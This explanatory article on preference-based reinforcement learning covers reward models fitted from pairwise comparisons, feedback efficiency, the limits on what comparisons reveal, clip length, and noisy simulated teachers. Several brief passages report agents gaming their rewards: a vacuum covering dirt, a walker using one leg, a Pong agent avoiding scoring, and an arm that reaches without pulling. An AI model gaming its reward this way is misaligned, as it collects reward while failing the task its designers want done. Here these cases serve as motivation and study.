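# Feedback Efficiency and Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning

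## Learning a task from pairwise comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a simulated animal, from choices between pairs of its behaviours. A teacher watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. An algorithm estimates a numerical reward from many such choices, and the agent learns to maximise that reward. The teacher is usually a person, though most experiments use a program instead.

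The method is a variant of reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error. Time runs in discrete steps. At step $t$ the agent receives a state $s_t$, a description of its situation (for a robot arm, perhaps the joint angles and the position of nearby objects), and takes an action $a_t$, such as a turning force for each motor. The rule that picks actions from states is the policy, usually a neural network. In the ordinary setting the environment answers each action with a new state and a number, the reward $r_t$. The agent's aim is a high return, the discounted sum of the rewards to come:

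$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

For many tasks, the hard part is writing the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward must be some function of the robot's sensors, but it is not clear which. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists four difficulties. First, an agent may collect the reward without doing the task, like a robot vacuum cleaner that hides dirt from its camera by covering it up. Second, the reward often has to both define the goal and guide the agent towards it,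 and it is hard to balance the two. Third, some outcomes, such as a patient's death in treatment planning, seem to call for an infinitely negative reward, which breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer has to use an arbitrary finite number instead. Fourth, when several aims compete, the designer must decide how much of one to trade for another, often without knowing the right amount. Even widely used benchmarks have such faults. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained a simulated two-legged walker on its benchmark's own reward, and it earned top scores by walking on one leg.

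A person could demonstrate the task instead, but not if the robot has many joints and a body quite unlike a human's. Recognising good behaviour is easier for the teacher than producing it. Christiano and colleagues also found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

### The learning loop

Implementations differ in detail, but nearly all of them cycle through the same steps.

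1. The agent acts in its environment under the current policy, which at the start is more or less random.
2. The program stores each step in a replay buffer: the state, the action, the next state, and the reward that the current reward model assigns.
3. At intervals the program draws pairs of segments from this store. A segment is a short run of consecutive states and actions, which the teacher sees as a clip. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds.
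4. The teacher answers each query. The answer may be the one clip, the other, or a tie. If the teacher cannot compare them, the program discards the query.
5. The program fits the reward model, a neural network that takes a state and an action and returns a number, to all the labels so far. Many implementations fit several such networks, a reward ensemble, and average them.
6. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, with the reward model's output in place of the missing reward.

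Then the cycle starts again. Once the feedback budget has run out, the agent can go on training against the last reward model.

The reward model makes the scheme practical because it can score every step an agent takes. An agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch. The teachers in the 2017 experiments judged less than 1% of what their agents did.

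Collecting labels repeatedly during training matters as much. Christiano and colleagues got poor results when they collected all the labels at the beginning. On the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same volley continued endlessly. Early clips show only how an untrained agent behaves, and a reward model fitted to them can be badly wrong once the agent's behavior changes.

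### From choices to a reward

A label says which clip is better, and the agent needs a number for every step. The bridge between them is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating the strength of competitors from the results of their matches. Call the two segments $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$. The reward model then predicts the teacher's choice as follows:

$$P_\psi[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r_\psi(s_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r_\psi(s_t^0, a_t^0) + \exp \sum_t \hat r_\psi(s_t^1, a_t^1)}$$

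The left side is the predicted probability that the teacher prefers segment $\sigma^1$ to segment $\sigma^0$, where $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The reward model $\hat r_\psi$ is a network with adjustable weights $\psi$, and the hat marks it as an estimate. The state and action at step $t$ are $s_t^1$ and $a_t^1$ in segment $\sigma^1$, and $s_t^0$ and $a_t^0$ in segment $\sigma^0$. Each sum is the total estimated reward over one segment. The exponential function $\exp$ converts that total to a positive number, so the fraction lies between 0 and 1.

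Only the difference between the two totals affects the result. If they are equal, the formula gives 50%. If $\sigma^1$ leads by 1, it gives 73%, and if $\sigma^1$ leads by 3, it gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess convert a rating gap into a probability of winning in the same way. Adding a constant to the reward of every step also changes no prediction, provided the clips are equally long. The labels therefore cannot determine the zero point of the reward, and Christiano and colleagues normalized the learned rewards to an average of zero.

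Fitting the model means choosing $\psi$ so that its predictions agree with the labels. Write $p$ for the probability that the formula above gives to $\sigma^1$, which leaves $1-p$ for $\sigma^0$. The usual measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{\mathcal{D}} \Big[\, y_1 \log p + y_0 \log (1-p) \,\Big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of answered queries and $|\mathcal{D}|$ is their number, so the loss is an average over all of them. The label is a pair of numbers, $(y_0, y_1)$: (1, 0) if the teacher chose $\sigma^0$, (0, 1) if the teacher chose $\sigma^1$, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. The logarithm is natural. Suppose the model gives $\sigma^1$ a 73% chance of being chosen. The loss on that query is $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31, if the teacher chooses $\sigma^1$, and $-\log 0.27$, about 1.31, if the teacher chooses $\sigma^0$. Training adjusts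 the weights to reduce the average loss, which tends to raise the estimated reward along the chosen clips and lower it along the rejected ones. A tie pulls the total estimated rewards of the two clips closer together.

### Why stored experience needs new rewards

The reward model changes after every round of labels, which complicates policy training. Christiano and colleagues chose on-policy methods because these work better when the reward changes. An on-policy algorithm learns only from experience that the current policy has just gathered, then discards it, so it needs a great deal of experience. An off-policy algorithm also learns from earlier policies' experience, stored in a replay buffer, so it can use one environment step for many updates.

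Most later work uses soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm from *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018). It combines an actor, which is the policy, with a critic, which estimates the return from each action. The actor is trained for both high reward and high entropy, meaning it should succeed at the task while acting as randomly as possible, so it keeps trying alternatives.

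Each step in the buffer keeps the reward it received when it was stored, which becomes outdated when the reward model changes. Suppose an early reward model gave a robot's forward lunge 0.8, and after another fifty labels the new model gives the same lunge −0.2. The buffer still holds 0.8, so a critic trained on it keeps learning that lunging is good, and the actor learns from the critic. Relabelling fixes this. Whenever the reward model changes, the program uses it to recompute every reward in the buffer. The teacher's labels stay the same, and nobody has to repeat them. On a four-legged walking task with 1,400 queries, Lee and colleagues found that relabelling alone improved performance markedly. It requires extra computation, which Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, consider the approach's main limitation.

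### Two kinds of efficiency

Feedback efficiency is how well the agent performs for a given number of queries, while sample efficiency is how well it performs for a given number of environment steps. An algorithm can do well on one and badly on the other.

Suppose two hypothetical algorithms both learn to open a drawer. Algorithm A needs 200 queries and 10 million steps, while algorithm B needs 5,000 queries and 500,000 steps. If a person answers each query in four seconds, A takes 13 minutes of their time and B takes more than five and a half hours. A is clearly the better choice in a fast simulator, where steps take almost no time. On a real robot arm that takes 20 steps a second, A has to run for almost six days and B for seven hours, so the choice is much less obvious.

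Feedback efficiency depends partly on sample efficiency. The agent receives labels while it trains, so if it improves slowly, a larger share of those labels goes to clips of clumsy behaviour. Lee and colleagues argue that the poor sample efficiency of on-policy methods also reduces their feedback efficiency.

### Test tasks and the scripted teacher

Most of the evidence comes from two sets of simulated tasks. The *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018) contains continuous control problems, and preference-based work mostly uses the locomotion tasks: a two-legged walker, a running cheetah and a four-legged "quadruped". The suite is still in standard use, and *V-Simba* (2026) reports that its tasks have 3 to 223 numbers per state and 1 to 38 per action. *Meta-World* (2019) has 50 manipulation tasks for one simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. Researchers score these tasks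 by success rate.

Both suites come with hand-written rewards, so experimenters can use a scripted teacher. This program adds up the true reward, which is hidden from the agent, over each of the two segments and labels the one with the larger total as preferred. The labels are immediate and free. Experimenters can also use the true reward to check how well the agent does. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), the first benchmark made for this field, divides the agent's average return by the return of an agent trained directly on the true reward, and compares that ratio under different feedback budgets.

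This set-up favours the method in two ways. First, a simulated teacher can answer far more queries than a person would accept. The *PEBBLE* experiments used up to 50,000 queries for opening a drawer, which would take a person about 55 hours at four seconds each. Second, the tasks in *B-Pref* have dense rewards, which give some signal at nearly every step. Lee and colleagues avoided sparse rewards partly because they introduce their own exploration problems. Good results on these tasks may therefore be little evidence of how well the method works when exploration is the main obstacle.

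The 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues used both human and scripted teachers. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 labels came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as useful as scripted ones to equally useful, except on one task, where they were more useful. With 1,400 scripted labels, the agents slightly outperformed those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave more guidance along the way. The hidden rewards in these tasks were easy to learn, since each was a simple quadratic function of the network's inputs. Each human result also comes from a single run. Seven Atari games were harder. Human teachers gave 5,500 labels per game, and on Breakout and Space Invaders the agent never matched ordinary training, even with scripted labels. In the most persuasive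 result, which has no benchmark score, one of the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips in under an hour, using 900 queries.

### History

The loop dates from 2011 and 2012. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), a robot demonstrated a candidate policy, an expert ranked it against others, and the robot used the rankings to build the next candidate. *APRIL*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), chose each demonstration to reduce the number of rankings needed, and a couple of dozen were enough on two small problems. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), replaced whole runs with short snippets. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues introduced deep neural networks, which let the method handle much more complex tasks. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier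 work on whole runs, but because the clips were short, human time rose less than tenfold. The loop has changed little since. *SPEAR* (2026) still uses it, but the teacher is a vision-language model, an AI system that interprets images and text.

### Where the loop falls short

Preference-based reinforcement learning often gives disappointing results on complex interactive tasks. Liu and Chen (2022), in *Task Decoupling in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Human-Robot Interaction*, attribute this to poor feedback efficiency and poor exploration of states and rewards. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, still say that the cost of feedback keeps the method from scaling. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, report that existing methods often settle too early on inferior policies.

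A choice between two clips gives the agent at most one bit of information. In the walker experiments of Lee and colleagues, the agent took 20,000 steps between feedback sessions. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent would have received 20,000 rewards in that time, while the preference-based agent received at most 140 choices.

The content of the clips also matters, because queries come from the agent's own experience. If the arm has never touched the drawer handle, the drawer stays shut in both clips of every query, and the teacher cannot indicate that an open drawer would be better. The reward model's estimate for an open drawer is then little more than a guess, and the policy may never go near the handle to collect the experience needed to correct it.

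Both failures end with the budget used up and the robot still doing the task badly, but they need different remedies. More labels on the same stored clips would help if information were all that was missing, but no number of labels will teach the arm about a handle it has never reached.

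## How much a single comparison reveals about the reward

A choice between two clips carries its full bit of information only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. If the learner already gives one answer the probability $p$, the information it can expect is the entropy:

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If $p$ is the predicted probability that the teacher prefers the first option, the entropy of the answer is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$, 0.84 bits at $p = 0.73$ and 0.06 bits at $p = 0.993$. The answer reveals at most this much about the reward, because some of the uncertainty comes from the teacher's inconsistency. A teacher who answers by coin toss, for example, is unpredictable but reveals nothing about the reward. A budget of 1,400 labels therefore provides at most 1,400 bits, or 175 bytes, of information about the reward.

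An ordinary reinforcement learning agent gets far more feedback than one trained on preferences. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a locomotion run lasts 2,000 episodes of 300 steps, which gives 600,000 rewards, or more than 400 for each label in a budget of 1,400. The ratio is larger in on-policy training. The 700 to 1,400 labels in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) amount to less than 0.01% of the training steps, so the agent took over 10,000 steps per label. Liu and Chen attribute the inefficiency of preference-based methods to having to learn a continuous reward from binary answers.

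The raw count overstates the disadvantage of learning from preferences, though, because the agent could have predicted most of those 600,000 rewards from earlier ones. The preference-based agent also gets a reward at every step from its reward model, and the labels are needed only to train that model. With 1,400 scripted labels, Lee and colleagues' agents matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward on three locomotion tasks. Yet the same researchers used up to 50,000 labels for opening a drawer. A comparison gives at most one bit in both kinds of task, so that limit alone cannot explain a 35-fold difference in the number of labels.

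### One answer for a hundred steps

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps earned a result. In the locomotion experiments of Lee and colleagues each segment has 50 steps, so a label constrains only this difference:

$$d = \sum_{t=1}^{50} \hat r_\psi(s_t^1, a_t^1) - \sum_{t=1}^{50} \hat r_\psi(s_t^0, a_t^0)$$

If the teacher chose $\sigma^1$, then $d$ should be positive, and any set of 100 step rewards that makes it positive agrees with the label. Training has no way to single out the steps that mattered, because the derivative of the loss with respect to each estimated reward in the chosen clip is the same for all 50 steps. It equals $-(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the chosen clip. If that probability was 73%, each derivative is $-0.27$, and training pushes all 50 rewards upwards equally, including the reward for the step at which the robot stumbled.

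It takes repeated comparisons to separate the good steps from the bad. If a stumble appears equally often in chosen and rejected clips, the increases and decreases in its estimated reward roughly cancel. A useful movement appears mostly in chosen clips, so its estimated reward rises. This works only if the clips are varied enough.

Suppose a robot arm is learning to open a drawer from two-step clips. In every clip so far, the arm has either reached for the handle and then pulled it, or waited for both steps. The teacher prefers the clips where it reaches and pulls. Reward A gives 1 for pulling and 0 for everything else, while reward B gives 1 for reaching and 0 for everything else.

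| Clip | Total under reward A | Total under reward B |
|---|---|---|
| reach, pull | 1 | 1 |
| wait, wait | 0 | 0 |
| reach, reach | 0 | 2 |

Rewards A and B both imply a 73% chance that "reach, pull" is preferred to "wait, wait", so they fit the labels equally well, and more labels on that pair would not help tell them apart. But an agent trained on A learns to pull, while an agent trained on B can get more reward by repeatedly reaching for the handle and leaving the drawer shut. Comparing "reach, reach" with "reach, pull" would distinguish the two rewards, because A is higher for the second clip and B is higher for the first.

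Longer clips make such mistakes more likely. Liu and Chen ask about whole episodes because a person can't judge a robot's service until it is complete, and they call credit assignment a tough challenge in long interactions.

### Differences that no comparison can detect

A well-chosen query settles the question of the drawer. Other ambiguities survive any number of queries.

The simplest ambiguity is a constant added to every reward, which cancels out when the two clips are equally long. The constant doesn't matter if all episodes have the same length, since every policy gains equally, but it does harm when the agent can end an episode itself. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe a grid world with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. If 2 is added to every reward, the agent earns +1 for each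 step it spends away from the goal, so the best policy is never to reach it. In their experiments on grid worlds where episodes could end early, the standard model failed catastrophically without a workaround, with both human and synthetic labels. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that adding certain pairs of clips eases the problem, and that the learned rewards then produced near-optimal behaviour more often.

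Christiano and colleagues avoided the issue by removing every episode ending that depended on the agent's behaviour, such as when the robot falls over, and replacing it with a penalty that the agent had to learn. Their stated aim was instead to make the labels the only source of guidance, since an early ending reveals something about the task.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what remains ambiguous after unlimited answers, for idealised tasks with finitely many states. Suppose the teacher compares whole episodes and errs exactly as often as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Then the answers fix the reward except in two respects. The reward of a step that the agent can never reach is arbitrary. Credit can also move along the agent's path. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$,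 the same number for all starting states, and change the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$ by

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole episode, the discounted changes add up to $-\Phi$ of the starting state. The returns of both episodes in a comparison shift by the same amount, so the answer stays the same. The optimal policies also stay the same, which makes this ambiguity harmless as long as the agent stays in the same environment.

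A teacher who never errs reveals less about the reward than one who sometimes errs, because an error-free answer shows only which total is larger, not by how much. Suppose a robot can leave a room by a short exit, which takes one step with a penalty of 10, or by a longer route of two equal steps. The longer route is better if each of its steps has a penalty of 4 (8 in total) and worse if each has a penalty of 6 (12 in total). With clips of one step, an error-free teacher prefers a step of the longer route to the short exit in both cases, so the labels are identical even though the best policy differs. Knox and colleagues show how to construct such a case for any fixed clip length.

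Chance has the same effect. In another of their examples, a safe action earns 0 and a gamble either wins 11 or loses 10, with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize is only 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the agent should play safe. An error-free teacher ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the agent can't learn from these rankings whether to gamble.

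The scripted teachers in most benchmarks make no errors. Skalse and colleagues find that most forms of feedback are precise enough to identify an optimal policy in a fixed environment, but that error-free comparisons are not. This does not seem to hurt benchmark results much, perhaps because a neural network interpolates sensibly between clips, though no theorem guarantees that it will.

Knox and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the assumption that people judge a clip by its total reward. In their illustration, one car speeds towards a wall it has not yet hit, and another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher total so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second. They propose that people instead judge a clip by how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones. They prove that unlimited comparisons made this way identify a reward with the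 right optimal policies, and in a delivery game their model predicted human choices better than the standard one. However, the proposal assumes that the teacher can recognise optimal behaviour, and the algorithm has to estimate the best achievable return while it is still learning the reward.

### Near-ties and lopsided pairs

If the teacher sometimes makes mistakes, the learner could eventually distinguish the two versions of the long way out by how often the teacher prefers the option with less reward. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that this happens about once in 404 answers if each step of the long way out carries a penalty of 4, and about once in 56 if the penalty is 6. The learner would have to ask about the same pair hundreds of times to notice the difference.

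This is an instance of saturation. The standard measure of how much one answer reveals about the size of the gap $d$ is its Fisher information. Under Bradley-Terry, it is

$$p(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

After $n$ independent answers about the same gap, the standard error of the estimate is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$.

| Gap $d$ | Chance that the better clip wins | $p(1-p)$ | Answers needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
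|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | about 130 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | about 550 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | about 3,800 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | about 550,000 |

Near-ties are therefore the best pairs for measuring how large a difference in reward is. But a single answer to a near-tie is almost random, so it is useful only when the model combines it with many others. People also make most of their mistakes on close pairs.

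A comparison in which one behaviour is clearly better can teach the model which one is preferred, but only once. If the model has no idea that an open drawer is preferred to a shut one, the first answer provides nearly one bit of information. Later answers about similar pairs provide almost none. If the model could already predict every answer in a budget of 1,400 with a calibrated confidence of 99.3%, the whole budget would yield about 81 bits.

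Careless mistakes make saturation worse. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because human errors do not vanish as the gap grows. If the better clip would otherwise win with probability $p$, it now wins with probability $0.05 + 0.9p$. This reduces the Fisher information from 0.0066 to about 0.0007 at a gap of 5, and by a factor of more than a thousand at a gap of 10. When the worse clip wins, the person may simply have made a mistake, so the result is no longer good evidence that the two clips are close.

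A gap of 5 is not large in these experiments. Lee and colleagues limit each estimated reward to between −1 and 1, so the total for a 50-step clip can range from −50 to 50, and an average difference of 0.1 per step produces a gap of 5. Training sets the scale of the rewards to match how consistent the answers are, so a person who often contradicts themselves will produce smaller gaps. A scripted teacher never contradicts itself, so training tends to widen the gaps until the limits on the network stop it.

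### How long a clip should be

People need some context to judge a clip. Christiano and colleagues found that raters took a while to understand even a short clip, and that beyond a certain length, rating time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. They used the shortest clips in that proportional range. Longer clips helped significantly more per clip but significantly less per frame. On the simulated robots, comparing single frames would have taken many more comparisons to get the same result, and Lee and colleagues also found that longer segments worked better than single steps. On the video game Qbert, agents trained on human feedback never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that even clips of one to two seconds were confusing.

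Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, analyze the effect of segment length mathematically in a related setting without comparisons. They divide an episode of $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments, and the agent gets feedback on each one. In the binary version, the feedback is a thumbs up or down, and the probability of a thumbs up is the logistic function of the segment's total reward. In the other version, the feedback is the total reward plus noise. Binary feedback rates a segment relative to a fixed zero, whereas a pairwise label rates it relative to another clip, so adding a constant to every reward does change the binary feedback.

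They measure learning by regret, the total return lost during learning compared with the best policy. For binary feedback, their upper bound on regret contains the factor

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H\, r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid an exponential factor of nearly this size. The cause is saturation again. The total for a long segment can be so high or so low that the answer is almost always the same, and the bound depends on the inverse of $p(1-p)$ at that extreme. Bounds on the number of pairwise queries contain exponential terms with a similar origin.

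The experiment used 100-step episodes and $r_{\max} = 0.5$, so the factor is about 3.5 with 20 segments per episode and about 70 billion with a single segment. Regret measured over 30,000 episodes rose steeply as the segments became longer, though it could not grow nearly as much as the factor.

With totals instead of thumbs, the number of segments hardly mattered. More segments give more observations, but each covers less of the episode, and when the aim is to estimate the return of the whole episode, these effects cancel. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extend both results to large state spaces in which the reward is a weighted sum of $d_f$ known features. For binary feedback, they prove that regret over $K$ episodes is at least of the order of

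$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H\, r_{\max}}{2m}\right) d_f \sqrt{Km}$$

They also let the algorithm choose where to cut each episode, and their analysis gave the best guarantee for equal segments.

These results count episodes, but a teacher's time depends on the number of answers, and $m$ segments need $m$ answers per episode. With a fixed total of $N = Km$ answers, the formula above gives an average loss per episode proportional to

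$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{N}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{H\, r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

This is smallest at $m = H r_{\max}/2$, when the largest possible total for a segment is 2. In the experiment of Du and colleagues, that would mean segments of four steps. Comparisons of longer segments saturate, while with shorter segments each answer covers too little behaviour. If the teacher gives totals instead of comparisons, the same calculation favours asking for one number for the whole episode. Both results are rough guides, since they rest on worst-case bounds and assume that a short clip is as easy to judge as a long one.

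Long clips are less wasteful in pairwise comparisons than in thumbs-up-or-down ratings, provided the program pairs them well. Saturation in a comparison depends on the gap between the two clips' total rewards, and that gap can be small for long clips of similar quality even if both totals are very large. Long clips still make it harder to tell which steps influenced the label, because the label applies to all the steps at once.

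### Scores, rankings and ties

If the main problem is that each answer contains too little information, richer answers should reduce the number needed. In theory, allowing ties raises the most a comparison can convey from 1 bit to 1.6 bits. A ranking of four clips can replace six separate comparisons and convey up to 4.6 bits, since there are 24 possible orders. A score from 0 to 10 in half-point steps can convey up to 4.4 bits.

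Liu, Wu and colleagues tested a method in which a teacher scores each complete episode from 0 to 10, and the program compares that score with those of all earlier episodes to produce pairwise labels. The program can form 44,850 pairs from 300 scores, but if the scores are in half-point steps, those pairs contain at most about 1,300 bits of information in total. On two locomotion and two manipulation tasks with a scripted teacher, the method did as well as PEBBLE or better, although PEBBLE received more than three times as many answers. Each result covers three runs.

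That supports the diagnosis, but less strongly than it seems to. Scoring required fewer answers from the teacher, but it may not have saved viewing time. Most of the scored episodes had 300 steps, while PEBBLE's teacher saw two 50-step clips per query. Three comparisons therefore covered as much behaviour as one such episode, and PEBBLE's teacher had at least as much to watch.

In an earlier test, however, Christiano and colleagues replaced comparisons with the exact true total reward for each segment and trained the reward model to predict it. This worked much worse than comparisons on the simulated robots, even though an exact total contains far more information. They attributed this to the widely varying scale of the rewards, which makes the totals hard to predict. On Atari, where they reduced each reward roughly to its sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better. The two studies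 are compatible, because Liu, Wu and colleagues use their scores only to decide which episode is better and how confident to be about it.

A more modest change is to have people grade how strongly they prefer one option. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* compared graded answers with ungraded ones on five simulated robot tasks and reported higher rewards for the graded answers, with both 700 and 1,400 labels. With either kind of answer, 1,400 labels generally did better than 700, so the amount of feedback still limited performance.

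Ties take even less effort from the teacher, who only has to say that neither clip is better. A tie is evidence that the reward gap between two clips is close to zero, which an error-free choice cannot provide. In Atari games with sparse rewards, Christiano and colleagues often had pairs in which neither clip earned any reward. They considered these ties informative as long as they were not too common.

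The usual objection to scores is that people give them less reliably than comparisons. Wirth and colleagues raise a similar concern about rankings. They note that a ranking contains more information than a binary preference, but that it is unclear whether an expert can convey the extra information reliably. They also cite experiments in which mixing numerical and preference queries worked better, and they call for more tests with human subjects.

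Liu, Wu and colleagues simulated unreliable scoring by adding random noise. They measured how much the noise changed the order of the scores with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and around 0 when their orders are unrelated. At a tau of about 0.8, performance fell only slightly, as long as the program treated pairs with similar scores as uncertain. At about 0.65, this precaution still helped on the button-pressing task but not on the running-cheetah task.

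Human users taught the button task with about 300 scores. The scoring screen showed them four earlier episodes with the scores they had given, which they could revise. That probably made their scoring more consistent, but it also meant they were comparing each episode with others rather than scoring it on its own.

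## Errors, ties and time when people compare behaviour

Most published figures for feedback efficiency come from scripted teachers, because testing several methods with people would take too long. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran five preference-based methods ten times each on a button-pressing task, with at least 10,000 labels per run. Testing this one task at one error rate therefore took at least 500,000 labels, which would take people more than 550 hours at four seconds per label.

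### Six simulated teachers

A perfect teacher is unrealistic, so Lee and colleagues gave *B-Pref* five flawed teachers besides the perfect one. All six judge clips by the benchmark's true reward $r$. For clips of $H$ steps, the basic rule is the Bradley-Terry model with two added constants:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp(\beta G^1)}{\exp(\beta G^0) + \exp(\beta G^1)}, \qquad G^i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \lambda^{H-t}\, r(s_t^i, a_t^i)$$

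The constant $\beta$ sets how consistent the teacher is. At $\beta = 0$ the teacher picks either clip with equal probability, and in the limit $\beta \to \infty$ it always picks the clip with the larger $G$. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much weight the teacher gives to the early steps of a clip, and at $\lambda = 1$ all steps count equally.

| Teacher | Rule |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with the larger total reward |
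| Stoc (stochastic) | Picks at random with the probability above, at $\beta = 1$ |
| Mistake | Gives the oracle's answer, but reverses it 10% of the time |
| Skip | Declines to answer if both totals are below a threshold |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the totals differ by less than a threshold |
| Myopic | Acts like the oracle, but with $\lambda = 0.9$ |

Stoc gives wrong answers mostly on close pairs, while Mistake gives them 10% of the time, however obvious the right answer is. Myopic puts about two-thirds of its weight on the last 10 steps of a 50-step clip.

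The thresholds for Skip and Equal rise as the agent improves. Each is a tenth of the average reward the current policy earns over the length of a clip. If a walker earns 400 in a 1,000-step episode, it earns an average of 20 per 50-step clip, so both thresholds are 2.

Each teacher has only one fault, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that none may exactly match a real person. Other papers use the same names for different rules. For example, the "skip" teacher in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) discards a random 10% of queries, regardless of what the clips show.

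### Which faults do harm

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and PrefPPO, which is their version of the 2017 method with a newer on-policy algorithm. Both did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. Wrong answers therefore did much more harm than missing or undecided ones.

On the Quadruped task, Skip and Equal gave better results than Oracle. A likely reason is that Oracle must prefer one clip even when the two total rewards are almost the same, and its label then pushes the reward estimates apart. Equal labels such pairs as ties, and Skip removes pairs in which neither clip shows much worth learning.

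Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with three methods: PEBBLE, their own method RIME, and MRN, which also adjusts the reward model to improve the critic. The table gives average returns on Quadruped over five runs.

| Method | Oracle | Equal | Skip | Myopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 620 | 743 | 776 | 623 |
| MRN | 683 | 667 | 653 | 526 |
| RIME | 678 | 784 | 756 | 688 |

Ties and skips helped PEBBLE and RIME but not MRN, and both of PEBBLE's gains were smaller than the standard deviation of its runs with the oracle, which was 194. Letting people call ties or decline to answer seems safe, but the evidence that this beats perfect labels is weak.

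### Why errors cost more when labels are few

Suppose a task depends on 20 separate questions, such as whether an open drawer is better than a shut one. The teacher answers wrongly 10% of the time, and the majority label decides each question.

| Labels per question | Total labels | Expected wrong labels | Chance of settling a question wrongly | Chance of settling all 20 correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
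| 1 | 20 | 2 | 10% | 12% |
| 3 | 60 | 6 | 2.8% | 57% |
| 5 | 100 | 10 | 0.9% | 84% |
| 9 | 180 | 18 | 0.09% | 98% |

The share of wrong labels is the same in every row, but with nine labels per question, the majority label is almost always correct. A method that collects only one label per question cannot correct errors by majority vote.

A wrong label can affect a reward model's training much more than a correct one. Suppose the model gives the better clip a 99.3% chance of being preferred. The derivative of the loss with respect to the gap between the clips' total predicted rewards then has magnitude 0.007 for a correct label and 0.993 for a reversed one, so one error contributes as much gradient as about 150 correct labels. With many labels on similar pairs, 10% of them reversed, the gradients balance when the model predicts 90%. With few labels, the network can fit the error.

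Cheng and colleagues tested how wrong labels affect PEBBLE when the number of labels is fixed. On the button task, with 10,000 labels, PEBBLE succeeded 93% of the time when 10% of the labels were wrong, but only 22% of the time when 20% were. On the walker, with 500 labels, its return fell from 749 to 490 to 230 as the error rate rose from 10% to 20% to 30%.

Doubling the label budget at a 20% error rate raised the walker's return from 490 to 656, but raised button-pressing success only from 22% to 26%. Extra labels can outweigh wrong ones only if they address the same questions. An agent with a misleading reward model may spend its time on the wrong behaviour, and new clips then show little else.

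The simplest precaution is label smoothing, which replaces the target of 1 for the chosen clip with 0.95. Lee and colleagues found only marginal gains from it, and Cheng and colleagues found none on the walker at a 30% error rate.

### Filtering out wrong labels

Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. A randomly reversed label contradicts the pattern, so early in training it usually has a high loss. RIME therefore sorts the labels by their loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the teacher's answer.

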